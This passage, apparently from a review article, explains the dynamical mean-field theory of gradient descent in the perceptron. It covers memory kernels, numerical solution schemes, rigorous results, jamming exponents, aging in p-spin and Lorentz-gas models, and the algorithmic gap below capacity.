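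$$\frac{\partial\psi(t,t')}{\partial t}=-[\tilde\nu(t)+\theta(-h(t))]\,\psi(t,t')+\int_{t'}^{t}M_R(t,u)\,\psi(u,t')\,du,\qquad\psi(t',t')=\theta(-h(t')).$$

The remaining two quantities are then

$$M_R(t,t')=\alpha\,\langle\theta(-h(t))\,\psi(t,t')\rangle,\qquad\tilde\nu(t)=\alpha\,\langle\theta(-h)\,[1-h(h+\kappa)]\rangle.$$

The equations form a closed system because the kernels determine the random histories of a gap, and averages over these histories must reproduce the same kernels. Manacorda and Zamponi point out that two of the formulas for $M_R$ in the paper by Agoritsas and colleagues lack a minus sign. Without that sign, the memory would push a weight away from its earlier values instead of towards them.

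From the kernels one can calculate two functions that describe the training run as a whole. The correlation C(t,t′) is the overlap between the weights at times t and t′, so C(t,t) = 1. The response R(t,t′) is the average change in a weight at time t after a small push on that weight at t′. They obey

$$\frac{\partial C(t,t')}{\partial t}=-\tilde\nu(t)\,C(t,t')+\int_0^tM_R(t,u)\,C(u,t')\,du+\int_0^{t'}M_C(t,u)\,R(t',u)\,du,$$

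$$\frac{\partial R(t,t')}{\partial t}=\delta(t-t')-\tilde\nu(t)\,R(t,t')+\int_{t'}^{t}M_R(t,u)\,R(u,t')\,du.$$

The first two terms on the right of the equation for C represent the spring and the memory. The third appears because the noise at time t is correlated with the earlier noise that shaped the weights at t′. In the equation for R, the delta function represents the push.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, write equations of this type in another form, which for the perceptron becomes

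$$h(t)=w(t)-\kappa+\int_0^tR(t,s)\,f(h(s))\,ds,$$

where w is a Gaussian process with covariance C(t,t′). Here w(t) is the product that the pattern would have with weights trained without it, and the integral adds up the effects of the pattern's own pull. Since C(t,t) = 1, w(t) has the same distribution at every time. A pattern left out of training is therefore violated with probability Φ(κ) however long training lasts, as one would expect for random labels.

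Manacorda and Zamponi rewrite the memory as a delayed friction. They define

$$\hat\chi(t,t')=\tilde\nu(t)-\int_{t'}^tM_R(t,u)\,du$$

and integrate by parts, which gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=f(h(t))-\hat\chi(t,0)\,[h(0)+\kappa]-\int_0^t\hat\chi(t,u)\,\frac{dh}{du}\,du+\eta(t).$$

The integral now contains past velocities instead of past positions, like the friction on a tracer in the Lorentz gas.

Besides thermal noise, the equations of Agoritsas and colleagues allow delayed friction in the original dynamics and a start from equilibrium at any temperature for which the weights have a single equilibrium state. An equilibrium start adds a term proportional to x(0), because adding x₀ also changes where the old weights begin. This case provides a check on the derivation, because if the noise has the same temperature as the start, the system stays in equilibrium and C(t,0) falls to a constant equal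 to the overlap q from the replica method.

### The start of training

At time zero, we can evaluate everything by hand. In the earlier example with α = 3 and κ = −0.5, c(0) = αΦ(κ) ≈ 0.93. The average in ν works out as ν(0) = −αΦ(κ), so the two parts of $\tilde\nu$ cancel exactly. There is no memory yet either, which leaves

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=f(h)+\eta(0).$$

The loss per weight is e = (α/2)⟨f(h)²⟩. A rise in a violated gap reduces f by the same amount, so

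$$\frac{de}{dt}=-\alpha\,\langle f(h)\,[f(h)+\eta(0)]\rangle=-\alpha\,\langle f(h)^2\rangle=-2e.$$

The noise drops out because at time zero it is independent of the gap and has mean zero. At that point, the other patterns make a given violation worse as often as they make it better. In the example, the loss per weight starts at 0.31 and initially falls at a rate of 0.63. The initial relative rate is the same for every density and margin.

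Once training is under way, f and η are no longer independent, because the constraints still violated are disproportionately the ones that the noise has pushed down. The kernels $M_C$ and $M_R$ describe these correlations, and the dynamics begin to depend on density.

### Very few patterns

When α is close to zero, all the kernels are close to zero as well, because each of them contains a factor α. Manacorda and Zamponi work out this dilute limit. Only the pattern's own pull remains:

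$$\frac{dh}{dt}=f(h),\qquad h(t)=\begin{cases}h(0)\,e^{-t}&\text{if }h(0)<0,\\h(0)&\text{if }h(0)\ge0.\end{cases}$$

Violated gaps shrink exponentially, and satisfied gaps don't move. An isolated violation therefore shrinks by a factor of e in one unit of time, so a hundredfold reduction takes 4.6 units.

In a perceptron with 1,000 weights, 100 patterns and κ = −0.5, about 31 constraints are violated at the start. Their gaps rise toward zero without crossing it, so training ends with about 31 contacts on the edge of the allowed region. The other 69 gaps keep their original Gaussian distribution. At higher densities, the pulls of other patterns move many violated gaps above zero and some satisfied ones below it.

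Averages over these simple histories give a first approximation to the kernels:

$$M_C(t,t')\approx\alpha\,a(\kappa)\,e^{-(t+t')},\qquad M_R(t,t')\approx\alpha\,\Phi(\kappa)\,e^{-(t-t')},$$

where a(κ) is the average squared violation of a constraint by random weights, about 0.21 at κ = −0.5. The memory of an earlier position thus fades within about one unit of time.

The covariance of the noise is a function of t multiplied by the same function of t′, so the whole noise history is a single random number times $e^{-t}$. The covariance matrix for 1,000 points in time therefore has only one nonzero eigenvalue. The zero eigenvalues don't affect the analysis, but they cause problems in numerical calculations.

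### How much mathematicians have proved

The cavity argument assumes that small effects stay small and that cross terms cancel, so it is not a proof. *Dynamical mean-field analysis of adaptive Langevin diffusions* (Fan, Ko and colleagues, 2025) traces the rigorous work back to models of disordered magnets. In 2021, Celentano and colleagues introduced a different approach and applied it to gradient flow in statistical models.

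Their approach divides time into small steps. In each step, gradient descent multiplies the weights by the matrix of patterns, applies a function to each product, and multiplies the results by the transposed matrix. Approximate message passing, a family of algorithms built from the same operations, already has an exact description for large random matrices. They therefore rewrite gradient descent as one of these algorithms, use that description to derive its behaviour, and then let the time step shrink to zero.

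Fan and colleagues extended this approach to linear regression with noisy dynamics whose force has a parameter that adapts during the run. They also made part of the cavity argument rigorous. By leaving out one coordinate and analysing the rest, they proved that the response function in the equations is the large-system limit of the average response of single coordinates. Earlier mathematical work had treated the response function only as part of the equations.

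Nishiyama and Imaizumi proved a similar result for a continuous-time model of stochastic gradient descent, which becomes ordinary gradient flow when the noise is zero. Their result covers two-layer networks and models with a single layer of weights and a nonlinear loss. The entries of the data matrix must be independent, with mean zero and equal variances, but they need not be Gaussian. Patterns with components ±1, for example, lead to the same equations.

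The theorem does not quite cover the perceptron. It requires the force and its first two derivatives to change smoothly with the gap, but the slope of f(h) = max(−h, 0) jumps from −1 to 0 at h = 0, so the squared hinge loss fails this condition. Rounding off the corner over a very small range of gaps would fix this and should barely affect training over a limited time. The theorem's setting also has no spherical constraint, although ν(t) acts much like the weight decay that the theorem allows.

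A more serious limitation is how long such results hold. Han (2025), in *Long-Time Dynamics and Universality of Nonconvex Gradient Descent*, notes that existing proofs for a fixed ratio of data to parameters cover a number of steps that stays constant or grows very slowly with the size of the system. Han says that finding conditions under which the equations remain valid for long times is an open problem.

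Han's example is phase retrieval, where the task is to recover a hidden vector from measurements whose signs are missing. A random starting point has a tiny overlap with the hidden vector, and gradient descent can amplify this overlap until it finds the vector. In the limit of infinitely many parameters, the initial overlap is exactly zero, so the mean-field equations do not describe this growth.

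A perceptron with random labels has no hidden vector, but saddles can cause the same difficulty. Suppose the weights are close to a saddle with one downhill direction, along which displacements grow like $e^{0.1t}$. With a million weights, the initial component along this direction is typically about a thousandth of the length of the weight vector, and it takes roughly 70 units of time to become comparable to that length. The escape time grows like $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of weights, so for infinite $N$ the weights never leave the saddle.

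Han's theorem covers gradient descent until it converges or diverges, but only when there are far more data points than parameters. In the perceptron, the ratio of patterns to weights is fixed at α, and this case remains open. The equations are therefore well justified at any fixed time in a very large system. Using them to describe the end of training also assumes that one may take N to infinity first and the training time to infinity afterwards.

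### Two ways to solve the equations

Even with infinitely many weights, Agoritsas and colleagues found no analytical solution to the equations away from equilibrium, and they left the numerical work to others. Manacorda and Zamponi tried two numerical schemes on the corresponding equations for soft spheres in infinite dimensions.

The first scheme treats the whole run at once. It fixes a final time and starts with all kernels equal to zero. It then generates many random histories of a gap, calculates the response along each, and averages over them to obtain new kernels. It repeats these steps with the new kernels until they stop changing. The first pass gives the dilute solution, and later passes add the effects of higher density.

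The second scheme computes the kernels forward in time. This is possible because the kernels at time t depend only on the dynamics up to t, and their values at time zero follow directly from the random start. The scheme extends every history by one small time step, averages over the histories to obtain the new kernel values, and uses these for the next step. It needs only one pass, but an early error affects all later steps.

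At short times the two schemes agreed with each other, as they should, and with direct simulations of the Lorentz gas in many dimensions. Manacorda and Zamponi could run them up to about t = 10, but the results became unreliable well before that. In the comparison with the Lorentz gas, the step-by-step scheme broke down near t = 1. An isolated violation shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 in ten units of time, but relaxation near jamming takes far longer, so they could not locate the jamming transition from these solutions.

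One of the two causes they identified is the noise. As gradient descent approaches its final state, the forces stop changing, and the noise at one time almost determines the noise at the next. The covariance matrix then has many eigenvalues close to zero, as in the dilute limit. The first scheme needs the eigenvectors of this matrix to generate the noise, and the second needs its inverse.

For example, if the noise values at two times both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9999, the inverse of the covariance matrix has entries of magnitude about 5,000. Small errors in the kernel then cause large errors in the next noise value. Smaller time steps amplify the errors further because neighbouring values become more strongly correlated.

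The other cause is specific to spheres. In infinite dimensions, the number of neighbours at an initial gap h₀ grows like $e^{h_0}$. Most neighbours that start far away never come into contact, but the few that do count heavily in the averages. A history that starts at a gap of 7 has about 1,100 times the weight of one that starts at zero. A few rare histories can therefore dominate a kernel, so the result fluctuates between sets of random histories.

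The perceptron should be easier in this respect, since its initial gaps have a Gaussian distribution. A milder version of the problem returns at strongly negative margins. At κ = −2, only about 2% of the gaps are initially violated, so most of the simulated histories contribute little to the kernels at first. The difficulty with the noise should affect the perceptron just as much, because its forces also stop changing at the end of training.

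### Reaching longer times

Numerical solutions have reached much longer times in the p-spin model. Its equations for C and R have the same form as the perceptron's, but its kernels are explicit functions of C and R. In a version with three-way interactions, for example, they are

$$M_C(t,t')=\tfrac32\,C(t,t')^2,\qquad M_R(t,t')=3\,C(t,t')\,R(t,t').$$

No random histories are necessary, and neither source of instability arises.

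The remaining obstacle is the amount of history a computer must store. C and R depend on two times, so memory use grows as the square of the number of time steps and computing time as the cube. With steps of 0.1, a run up to t = 10⁷ would involve about 10¹⁶ pairs of times. Calculations with equal time steps reached only about t = 1,000.

*DYNAMITE* (Lang, Citro and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver that reaches times of about 10⁷. It stores C and R at a fixed set of ratios t′/t, with most points near 0 and 1, where the functions change fastest. The solver takes longer time steps as the system slows down, and regularly deletes stored times that it can reconstruct from their neighbours. The computing time eventually grows in proportion to t, and in their tests the memory use grew roughly like $t^{1/3}$.

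The solver reproduced the known results for p-spin models with high accuracy. For instance, after a quench to zero temperature in the three-way model, the energy approached its final value as $t^{-2/3}$, which agrees with an analytical argument. However, the interpolation does not force R to stay positive, and under some conditions unphysical oscillations can appear and grow.

Lang and colleagues designed the method for any equations in which C and R determine the kernels, and they suggest using it for other models. In the broadest sense, this includes the perceptron, because its gap equation can be written with C and R alone, as in the form Nishiyama and Imaizumi use. But no formula gives the perceptron's kernels from C and R, so one would have to simulate many random histories at each new time and average over them. The published examples are all p-spin models, which don't need this step.

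Lang and colleagues estimate that a solution remains stable up to time $t$ only if its relative errors stay below about $1/t$. An average over $n$ random histories has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt n$. If the same requirement holds for the perceptron, reaching $t = 1{,}000$ would take about a million histories, and $t = 10^7$ about $10^{14}$. Plain random sampling is therefore unlikely to reach times as long as those in the p-spin calculations, though a better way of computing the averages might.

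The difficulties with spheres do not rule out useful solutions for the perceptron at moderate times. Pierfrancesco Urbani had solved the perceptron's gradient-descent equations numerically by 2022. Manacorda and Zamponi thank him for sharing the results, then unpublished, but do not say how far in time the solutions extended.

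## What gradient descent does when it succeeds and when it is trapped

Numerical solutions of the mean-field equations become unreliable early in a training run. The end of a successful run can still be worked out by hand, because by then the remaining violations are tiny, the noise has almost vanished, and only the memory of recent motion matters. The end of an unsuccessful run is much harder to describe, and physicists' expectations for the perceptron in that case come mostly from other models.

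### Stopping on the shore

Hwang and Ikeda (2019), in *Force balance controls the relaxation time of the gradient descent algorithm*, trained perceptrons with 256 weights at margins κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5. They started from random weights and stopped when the typical force on a weight fell below 10⁻¹⁰. At κ = −0.5, the loss fell exponentially to zero for α = 3, 4 and 4.25, but levelled off at a positive value for α = 5. At κ = 0.5, the same change happened near α = 1, close to the capacity of 0.961. The loss curves at the two margins looked similar, although the problem is convex only at κ = 0.5.

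Folena and colleagues compare the region of solutions to a lake at the bottom of a landscape. Gradient descent runs downhill and stops at the shore, because a violated constraint exerts a force only until its gap reaches zero, and without inertia nothing carries the weights any further. A finite fraction of the constraints therefore end with a gap of exactly zero. Slowly cooled noisy dynamics instead explores the whole lake and ends at a typical point in the interior, where c = 0 and every direction is flat.

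Both end points have zero loss, but the one on the boundary of the solution region is more fragile. If c = 0.5 and N = 1,000, then 500 constraints have no slack, and a tiny random change in the weights violates about half of them. A typical interior point still satisfies every constraint after any sufficiently small change.

The final contact number c grows with the density of patterns α. With very few patterns, c is αΦ(κ), the number of constraints per weight that random weights violate. At κ = −0.5 this formula predicts c = 1 at α ≈ 3.2, but in Hwang and Ikeda's simulations c reached 1 only at the gradient-descent threshold, near α = 4.5. So by then the gradient terms from other patterns must have pushed many initially violated constraints past the point where they are just satisfied.

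### How quickly the memory fades

Manacorda and Zamponi solved the late stage of a successful run for soft spheres, and the perceptron's equations lead to the same result. Assume that the loss goes to zero and the weights come to rest. Then ν vanishes along with the violations, and the stiffness $\tilde\nu$ tends to the final contact number c. A satisfied constraint with a positive gap no longer responds to small disturbances. For a contact, the response ψ depends only on the time τ since the disturbance:

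$$\frac{d\psi}{d\tau}=-(1+c)\,\psi(\tau)+\int_0^\tau M_R(\tau-u)\,\psi(u)\,du,\qquad \psi(0)=1 .$$

There are c contacts per weight, so the memory kernel is $M_R=c\,\psi$. Multiplying the equation by c turns it into a closed equation for the kernel:

$$\frac{dM_R}{d\tau}=-(1+c)\,M_R(\tau)+\int_0^\tau M_R(\tau-u)\,M_R(u)\,du,\qquad M_R(0)=c .$$

The Laplace transform $\hat M(s)=\int_0^\infty e^{-s\tau}M_R(\tau)\,d\tau$ replaces the integral by a product. This leaves the quadratic equation $s\hat M-c=-(1+c)\hat M+\hat M^2$, whose relevant solution is

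$$\hat M(s)=\frac{1+c+s-\sqrt{(1+c+s)^2-4c}}{2}.$$

The slowest decay comes from the singular point closest to s = 0. Here that is the point where the square root vanishes, $s=-(1-\sqrt c)^2$, so at long times

$$M_R(\tau)\propto\tau^{-3/2}\,e^{-(1-\sqrt c)^2\tau}.$$

For c = 0.5 the rate is (1 − 0.707)² ≈ 0.086, and the exponential factor falls by a factor of e in about 12 units of time. For c = 0.9 the rate is (1 − 0.949)² ≈ 0.0026, and the same reduction takes about 380 units, compared with one unit for an isolated violation. At c = 1 the exponential factor disappears, leaving the power law $\tau^{-3/2}$.

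Setting s = 0 gives $\hat M(0)=c$, so the spring and the memory cancel exactly for weights that have stopped moving. Without this cancellation, the spring would pull the weights towards zero after all the constraints were satisfied. Manacorda and Zamponi also find that the response to a small push never decays to zero. In the perceptron's units it levels off at 1 − c, or a tenth of the push at c = 0.9, because nothing restores the weights along the fraction 1 − c of directions that are flat.

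The derivation gives everything in terms of c but does not determine c, which depends on the whole run from the random start. The derivation therefore cannot locate the threshold.

### One slow direction

The rate (1 − √c)² is also the smallest nonzero curvature in the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum of the final state, but it does not set the training time. Hwang and Ikeda computed the Hessian at the end of each successful run and found one eigenvalue, λ₁, well below all the other nonzero ones. Close to the threshold, λ₁ shrank much faster than the rest, and the training time was inversely proportional to it. The second-smallest nonzero eigenvalue followed the Marchenko–Pastur prediction.

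A short calculation connects this slow direction to the balance of forces. Late in training, the distance to the final weights shrinks like $e^{-\lambda_1t}$, so the loss shrinks like $e^{-2\lambda_1t}$. Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared length of the net force $F_{\rm net}$ along the sphere. Dividing that rate by twice the loss gives

$$\lambda_1=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{|F_{\rm net}(t)|^2}{2H(t)} .$$

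In a trapped state, the violated patterns' contributions to the gradient cancel, so the numerator is zero while the loss is positive. In a successful run, the numerator and the loss both go to zero, and their ratio can stay finite. If the ratio changes continuously across the threshold, it must vanish there. So just below the threshold, the contributions from the last violated patterns nearly cancel, and training is very slow even though some loss remains.

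The Marchenko–Pastur law does not capture this because it assumes that the contact patterns are independent, whereas the near-balance of forces makes them strongly correlated along one direction. A single direction among N also contributes nothing to the eigenvalue density when N is infinite, so the calculation by Manacorda and Zamponi cannot show it either.

The argument does not depend on the sign of κ, and Hwang and Ikeda saw the slow mode at both margins. Away from the threshold, λ₁ was almost the same for 128 and 256 weights, so the training time below the threshold should stay finite in large perceptrons, both convex and non-convex.

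### How steeply the training time grows

At negative margins c tends to 1 at the threshold, so 1 − c is a natural measure of the distance from it. Hwang and Ikeda estimated how λ₁ depends on this distance by starting from a perfectly balanced state with N contacts and removing the N(1 − c) weakest. Small forces at jamming follow $P(f)\propto f^\theta$, so the strongest force among those removed scales as $f_*\sim(1-c)^{1/(1+\theta)}$. The removed pulls point in random directions and leave a net force per weight of about $f_*(1-c)^{1/2}$. Squaring it gives

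$$\lambda_1\sim f_*^2\,(1-c)\sim(1-c)^{(3+\theta)/(1+\theta)},$$

an exponent of 2.41. The estimate assumes that gradient descent ends in the least stable state possible for its number of contacts.

Their simulations gave 2.55 ± 0.15, which agrees with this prediction. Folena and colleagues, however, quote a scaling argument in which the training time diverges with exponent (4 + 2θ)/(1 + θ) ≈ 3.41, exactly one more than Hwang and Ikeda predicted.

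| Origin of the exponent | Exponent | Increase in training time as 1 − c falls from 0.1 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum | 2 | 100-fold |
| Hwang and Ikeda, force argument | 2.41 | 260-fold |
| Hwang and Ikeda, simulation at κ = −0.5 | 2.55 ± 0.15 | 350-fold |
| Scaling argument quoted by Folena and colleagues | 3.41 | 2,600-fold |

The perceptron data fit the lower prediction better, but the power law holds only over a limited range in such small systems, because λ₁ stops falling once 1 − c is about 1/N. Folena and colleagues say that 3.41 agrees with some numerical results but is very hard to test precisely, and that nobody has derived it from the mean-field equations.

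Simulations of spheres have not settled the question. According to Interiano-Alberto, Morse and Hoy (2024), in *Critical-like slowdown in thermal soft-sphere glasses via energy minimization*, published exponents range from about 1.6 to 3.7. They found an exponent of about 2 in packings of 100,000 spheres in three dimensions, but caution that the minimisation algorithm can change the exponent and that another study disputes whether a true critical exponent exists. The starting point also made a large difference. Equilibrating the spheres for longer before minimising raised the jamming density from about 0.648 to 0.674 and, at a fixed density, reduced the relaxation time by roughly two orders of magnitude.

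In the convex case, with positive κ, the smallest curvature above capacity is ν. Since ν grows in proportion to the distance from capacity, the training time diverges as the inverse of that distance. A solvable convex model in *Universality of classical and quantum SAT-UNSAT transitions of convex continuous satisfaction problems* (2022) has the same exponent of 1 on the satisfiable side.

### Trapped without standing still

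Above the gradient-descent threshold, the meaning of "trapped" depends on the order in which N and time go to infinity. In a perceptron of fixed size, gradient flow comes to rest at positive loss, typically in a local minimum. If N goes to infinity first, the loss per weight can approach a positive limit while the weights never stop moving. "Trapped" therefore means only that the loss per weight has a positive limit, whether or not the weights settle in a local minimum.

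Comparing the weights at two times distinguishes the two situations. Let t_w be the time since the start of training, and let C(t_w + t, t_w) be the overlap between the weights at t_w and the weights at t_w + t. If the weights settle in a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, this overlap tends to 1 for every t as t_w grows. In an aging system, the overlap keeps falling with t, but it falls more slowly the larger t_w is, and this slowing never stops. In the simplest kind of aging, C depends only on the ratio t/t_w, so if the overlap takes 100 units of time to drop to 0.8 after t_w = 100, it takes 10,000 units after t_w = 10,000.

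An aging system never reaches equilibrium, and physicists distinguish two cases. In weak ergodicity breaking, the overlap C(t_w + t, t_w) falls to zero as t grows, for every fixed t_w. The system eventually moves away from any position it has reached, but takes longer to do so as it ages. In strong ergodicity breaking, the overlap keeps a positive limit, so the system remains confined to a region around its earlier position.

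Gradient flow only goes downhill, so neither kind of aging requires the system to cross barriers. The system can keep moving because it passes one saddle after another, but each has fewer downhill directions than the last and so takes longer to escape.

### A solved case: the p-spin models

The spherical p-spin models show this mechanism most clearly. Their variables lie on the same sphere as the perceptron's weights, but the energy is a sum of products of p variables with random Gaussian coefficients. There are no constraints and no zero-energy lakes. For p = 3, the curvatures at a typical stationary point with energy e per variable form a semicircle centred at −3e with radius 2√3. The lowest curvature is therefore −3e − 2√3, and it vanishes at the threshold energy

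$$e_{\rm th}=-\frac{2}{\sqrt3}\approx-1.155 .$$

Typical stationary points are saddles above the threshold energy, marginal at it, and stable minima below it. From a random start, gradient descent approaches the threshold energy and goes no lower, although exponentially many deeper minima exist.

Folena and colleagues give a simple argument for how fast it approaches, which they credit to Federico Ricci-Tersenghi. At an energy Δe above the threshold, the semicircle extends a distance 3Δe below zero. Its density grows like a square root from the edge, so the fraction of downhill directions is proportional to $\Delta e^{3/2}$. Suppose the force keeps turning at random relative to these directions. The time to find one is then proportional to $\Delta e^{-3/2}$, which means

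$$\Delta e\propto t^{-2/3}.$$

A heuristic argument predicts that the excess energy falls as time to the power −2/3, so running a thousand times longer cuts it by a factor of 100. Numerical solutions of the model's equations confirm the exponent. In the pure model, which has a single value of p, descent from a random start also shows weak ergodicity breaking.

When gradient descent starts from a configuration equilibrated at a low enough temperature, it converges exponentially fast to a stable minimum and keeps a positive overlap with its starting point. Slow relaxation is therefore a sign of marginal states.

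Mixed models, which combine interactions with different values of p, also have an intermediate case. In the model with three-way and four-way interactions, Folena and colleagues describe a range of starting temperatures from which descent slows down as a power law but retains memory of its starting configuration. It ends in marginal states below the threshold energy. Marginal states exist over a range of energies in these models because energy alone no longer fixes the curvature.

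### Mixed models from a random start

It was unclear for some time whether a completely random start can also leave a lasting memory. In 2022, Manacorda and Zamponi pointed to results for several glass models, including mixed spherical ones, that suggested it could. In August 2026, Lang, Citro and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Aging Phase Diagram and Exact Asymptotic Energies of Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses*. In every solution they found for mixed models with two kinds of interaction, the system's overlap with its state at any fixed earlier time eventually falls to zero.

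Their method extends the solution that Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan found for the pure model in 1993. In equilibrium at temperature T, the response to a push follows from the correlations through R = (1/T) ∂C/∂t′. Cugliandolo and Kurchan showed that an aging system obeys a similar relation,

$$R(t,t')=X(C)\,\frac{\partial C(t,t')}{\partial t'},$$

so 1/X acts as an effective temperature even though gradient flow has no thermal noise. The pure model has one effective temperature for all slow motion. In mixed models X can depend on C, and the effective temperature then differs between small recent displacements and large old ones.

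Let k(q) be the covariance of the energies, per variable, of two configurations with overlap q. The energy that gradient flow approaches is

$$E_\infty=-\frac{k'(1)}{\sqrt{k''(1)}}-\int_0^1k'(q)\,X(q)\,dq .$$

For the pure three-way model with k(q) = q³, X is constant at 1/√6, and the formula gives −3/√6 − 1/√6 ≈ −1.633, which is again the threshold energy. It differs from −1.155 only because Folena and colleagues use half this covariance, which divides energies by √2.

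Lang and colleagues compared these energies with an algorithmic bound, $-\int_0^1\sqrt{k''(q)}\,dq$, the lowest energy that known algorithms reach in a time polynomial in N. In the pure three-way model the bound is also −1.633, so gradient descent does as well as any known efficient method. For mixtures of pairwise and nine-way interactions, the older formula with a single effective temperature paradoxically predicted that gradient descent would go below the bound once the pairwise share exceeded about 0.65. In the new solution, a continuous range of effective temperatures appears when the share passes 3/7, and the predicted energy never falls below the bound. Above a share of about 0.964 the whole range is continuous, and gradient descent reaches the bound exactly. In mixtures of three-way and higher interactions, it always stops above the bound.

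The calculation assumes a hierarchy of widely separated timescales, local equilibrium on each, and dynamics that selects the solution with the highest energy. Lang and colleagues tested two mixtures by solving the full equations numerically. The results moved towards the predictions, but very slowly, especially for large displacements. The loss of all memory is therefore a theoretical prediction that no run has been long enough to show.

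### A particle among obstacles in up to 22 dimensions

The p-spin models lack the contacts that define jamming. To study gradient descent with contacts, Manacorda and Zamponi simulated the random Lorentz gas in 2 to 22 dimensions. In this model, one soft tracer moves among fixed obstacles. The tracer started at the origin and moved down the energy gradient until its speed fell below 10⁻⁸.

Filling a large region with obstacles is impossible in high dimensions, so the simulations included only obstacles within a distance 1 + A/d of the tracer's starting point, in units of the obstacle radius. This requires about $d\hat\varphi(1+A/d)^d$ obstacles, or about 24,000 at d = 20, density 3 and A = 7. The results are valid as long as the tracer stays away from the edge of this region.

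They looked closely at one density on each side of the transition:

| | Density $\hat\varphi$ = 1 | Density $\hat\varphi$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Falls exponentially to zero in high dimensions | Levels off above zero |
| Speed | Falls exponentially | Falls as a power law, for longer in higher dimensions |
| Final contacts per dimension | About 0.5 | More than 1 |
| Distance from the start | Settles quickly | Still rising slowly at late times in high dimensions |

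The right-hand column looks like aging, but the rise in distance was modest, and Manacorda and Zamponi call their data inconclusive on whether the rise continues. In any finite dimension the tracer eventually stops, though it stops later and farther away as the dimension increases.

The final distance from the start also grew with density, whereas in thermal equilibrium a tracer stays closer to its starting point in a denser medium. In gradient descent, a denser medium means a higher starting energy, and the tracer crosses several valleys on its way down before it stops. Whether the distance becomes infinite at the transition is an open problem. At high density, many tracers left the region that contained obstacles, and even A = 9 was too small for reliable averages.

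Up to the transition, the contact number stayed close to half the density, as the formula for very dilute obstacles predicts, so it reached 1 near a density of 2. Beyond the transition, the final energy grew as the square of the distance from it. Manacorda and Zamponi fitted the energy and pressure curves, extrapolated to infinite A and d, and estimated the threshold density at 2.1 ± 0.2.

### Spheres without structure

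Charbonneau and Morse (2023) tested these findings in a different model that should have the same infinite-dimensional limit (*Jamming, relaxation, and memory in a structureless glass former*). The model contains many moving spheres, but each pair interacts as if one were displaced by a fixed random amount. A sphere's neighbours are therefore usually not neighbours of each other, which removes the local structure that complicates ordinary liquids.

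At densities of 2 and 6, which correspond to 1 and 3 in the Lorentz gas, the energy again fell exponentially on one side of jamming and as a power law on the other. The slow drift away from the starting point was clearer than in the Lorentz gas and visible even in two dimensions.

Charbonneau and Morse defined the threshold as the density at which half of all runs jam, and extrapolation to infinite dimension gave 5.37 ± 0.10. In Lorentz gas units that is about 2.7, well above 2.1 ± 0.2. The results already disagree far below jamming. At density 2 the final contact number was approaching about 0.425 instead of 0.5, and smaller time steps hardly changed it. Charbonneau and Morse suspect that the Lorentz gas approaches its limit more slowly than it seems, and note that some of its runs below jamming fail to reach zero energy in finite dimensions. A separate algorithm that inflates hard spheres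 gave 5.1 ± 0.3, which supports their value.

The difference matters because hard spheres in thermal motion freeze at 4.81, between 5.37 and the Lorentz gas value of 4.2 for many spheres. If 5.37 is right, gradient descent jams only systems that would also be glassy in thermal motion. That estimate has better support, but the two models should agree in infinite dimension, and nobody has explained why their extrapolations differ.

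Charbonneau and Morse also varied the temperature at which they equilibrated the spheres before descent. Below a certain starting temperature, the slowdown changed from a power law to an exponential, as in the p-spin models. The final energy depended on the starting temperature over the whole range they studied, with no sharp threshold above which it became constant. A perceptron that starts from partly trained weights may therefore reach a different loss from one that starts from random weights, even under the same dynamics.

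### Aging in the perceptron itself

For the perceptron, simulations show that the loss levels off above zero when there are too many patterns, and that the final minima are marginal. Hwang and Ikeda also found that the smallest eigenvalue changed strongly with N above the threshold but not below it, as expected if the relaxation time becomes infinite in large systems. They left measurements of aging for future work.

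Folena and colleagues expect a trapped perceptron at negative margin to behave like a mixed p-spin model, with the loss approaching its limit as $t^{-2/3}$ and weak ergodicity breaking, but they wrote in 2022 that nobody had checked this carefully. The evidence from spheres is mixed. They cite exponents of about 0.84 in two dimensions and 0.70 in three, and Charbonneau and Morse found that the exponent depends on the distance from jamming. The 2026 results for mixed p-spin models also make the expectation less specific, because different mixtures have different hierarchies of effective temperatures. The formulas for the energies of mixed p-spin models do not carry over to the perceptron, whose loss is not a Gaussian function of the weights.

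Even if forgetting were complete, the overlap between the perceptron's weights at two late times should fall to a positive value rather than zero. Moving the weights towards the sum of all the patterns satisfies more constraints on average, so they acquire a component along this direction early in training and should keep it. A measurement would have to separate this common component from real memory.

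The size of the system is a bigger obstacle. At a marginal minimum, the density of curvatures grows like the square root of the curvature λ, so about $N\lambda^{3/2}$ directions have a curvature below λ. The softest direction in a finite perceptron therefore has a curvature of about $N^{-2/3}$, and relaxation becomes exponential after a time of about $N^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, this time is only about 40 units for the 256 weights in Hwang and Ikeda's simulations. With 10,000 weights it is about 460, but at α = 5 the patterns contain 500 million numbers, and every step of gradient descent uses all of them.

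## How close gradient descent gets to the true capacity

With a negative margin, a perceptron can have solutions that gradient descent from a random start does not find. This happens at densities between the gradient-descent threshold and the capacity. Researchers call this range the hard region, or the algorithmic gap. It is empty for margins of zero or more.

A density that is hard for gradient descent may not be hard for another algorithm, because each algorithm has its own threshold. The problem itself is hard only if every efficient algorithm fails, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a power of N. Showing that particular algorithms fail doesn't prove that all of them do, so claims of general hardness rest on theorems about large families of algorithms and on conjectures about the rest.

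### Early measurements

Franz and Parisi's simulations jammed at κ ≈ −0.431. Their text gives the density as α = 3, where the replica-symmetric formula allows solutions up to κ ≈ −0.24. The hard region would then be very wide. Solutions with margin −0.43 exist up to α ≈ 4.1, so a method that fails at α = 3 would reach less than three quarters of the capacity.

Later simulations suggest that the correct density is α = 4, in which case the hard region is narrow. Interpolating between Stojnic's capacities gives κ ≈ −0.41 as the largest margin with solutions at this density. Near that margin, lowering κ by 0.01 raises the capacity by about 0.07, so a jamming margin of −0.431 corresponds to a density about 4% below capacity. The margins from the later simulations, −0.42 and −0.409, correspond to a shortfall of about 2% and no measurable shortfall, respectively.

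Differences this small are hard to interpret in perceptrons as small as Franz and Parisi's, because with 100 weights the number of patterns a perceptron can satisfy varies between samples by something like 10 in 400, or 2.5%. Franz and Parisi also follow one minimum while the obstacles shrink around the particle, rather than training at a fixed margin.

### The exact capacity and the shortfall

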